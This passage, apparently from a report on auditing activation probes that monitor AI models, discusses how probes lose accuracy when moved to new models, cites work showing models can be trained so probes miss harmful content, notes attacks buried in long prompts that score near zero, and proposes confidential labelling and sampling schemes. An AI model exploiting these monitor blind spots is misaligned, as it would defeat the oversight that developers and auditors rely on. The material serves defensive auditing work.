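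In the safety tests, the probe predicted whether another AI model would label an answer unsafe. Moving the probe to a new model lowered its average AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on another. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred probe reached only 0.58 and 0.67, though the 0.58 is unreliable because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a transferred probe did little better than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe fitted directly to that model reached about 0.79. An auditor without labels from the private model would not have noticed the failure.

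*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that models can also be trained so that probes miss what they should detect. Auditors therefore have reason to check the training as well as the probe.

### Labels for conversations that the auditor can't read

The auditor needs labelled conversations from the developer's own traffic to set a threshold, measure the probe's errors and test it again after an update. There seems to be no established way to get them without giving up confidentiality, but the jointly guarded server described earlier suggests one:

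1. The developer commits to the conversations and their scores. The two sides then draw 300 of the 1,200 flagged conversations at random, along with a sample of unflagged ones.
2. Software removes names and other personal details. Readers whom both sides accept, and who have signed confidentiality agreements, label the conversations in the guarded room.
3. Only the totals leave the room.

If the readers find that 50 of the 300 flagged conversations are harmful, the auditor can conclude that roughly 150 to 250 of the 1,200 flags are correct. This takes far less work than labelling 384,000 harmless conversations because the readers concentrate on the records where harm is most common. *Counting the Uncounted* similarly applies its correction only to reports that a first filter has selected, about 78% of which are true cases.

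Harmful conversations that the probe misses are harder to count. If the readers label 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, there could still be about 1,000 harmful ones among the rest. They can improve the estimate by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. If they read one in ten of those, each harmful one they find counts as ten in the estimate. This doesn't help with attacks that score near zero, such as those buried in very long prompts. To measure how often the probe misses these, the auditor can plant its own examples and count how many the probe flags.

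Choosing who reads the conversations may be the hardest part. The developer's safety staff know the material and may already review flagged conversations, but they have a stake in the result. Outside experts don't, but users may object to strangers reading their messages. A reasonable compromise is for the developer's staff to label everything and for outsiders to check a random sample. A language model in an enclave could label many more conversations without anyone reading them, but someone would first have to compare its labels with human ones, since it might miss the same cases as the probe.

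Human labels aren't fully reliable either. When people rated the behaviour of AI models from 0 to 5 for *PreAct-Bench*, their agreement averaged 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The developer and auditor therefore need a written definition of "help with a cyberattack" before labelling starts, and probably two people to label each conversation.

The developer could also ask users to donate conversations. Donations could supply the 3,000 harmless examples for setting a threshold, though volunteers may not be typical users. They would supply few harmful examples, because people who want malware are unlikely to volunteer.

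Labels for users' requests, unlike probes, stay valid after a model update, because a request for malware is still a request for malware when a new model reads it. The auditor and the developer could keep the labelled conversations sealed in an enclave, run them through each new version of the model, and test or refit the probe on the resulting activations. They would need new labels when users start asking for different things, and for any hazard that depends on how the model replies.
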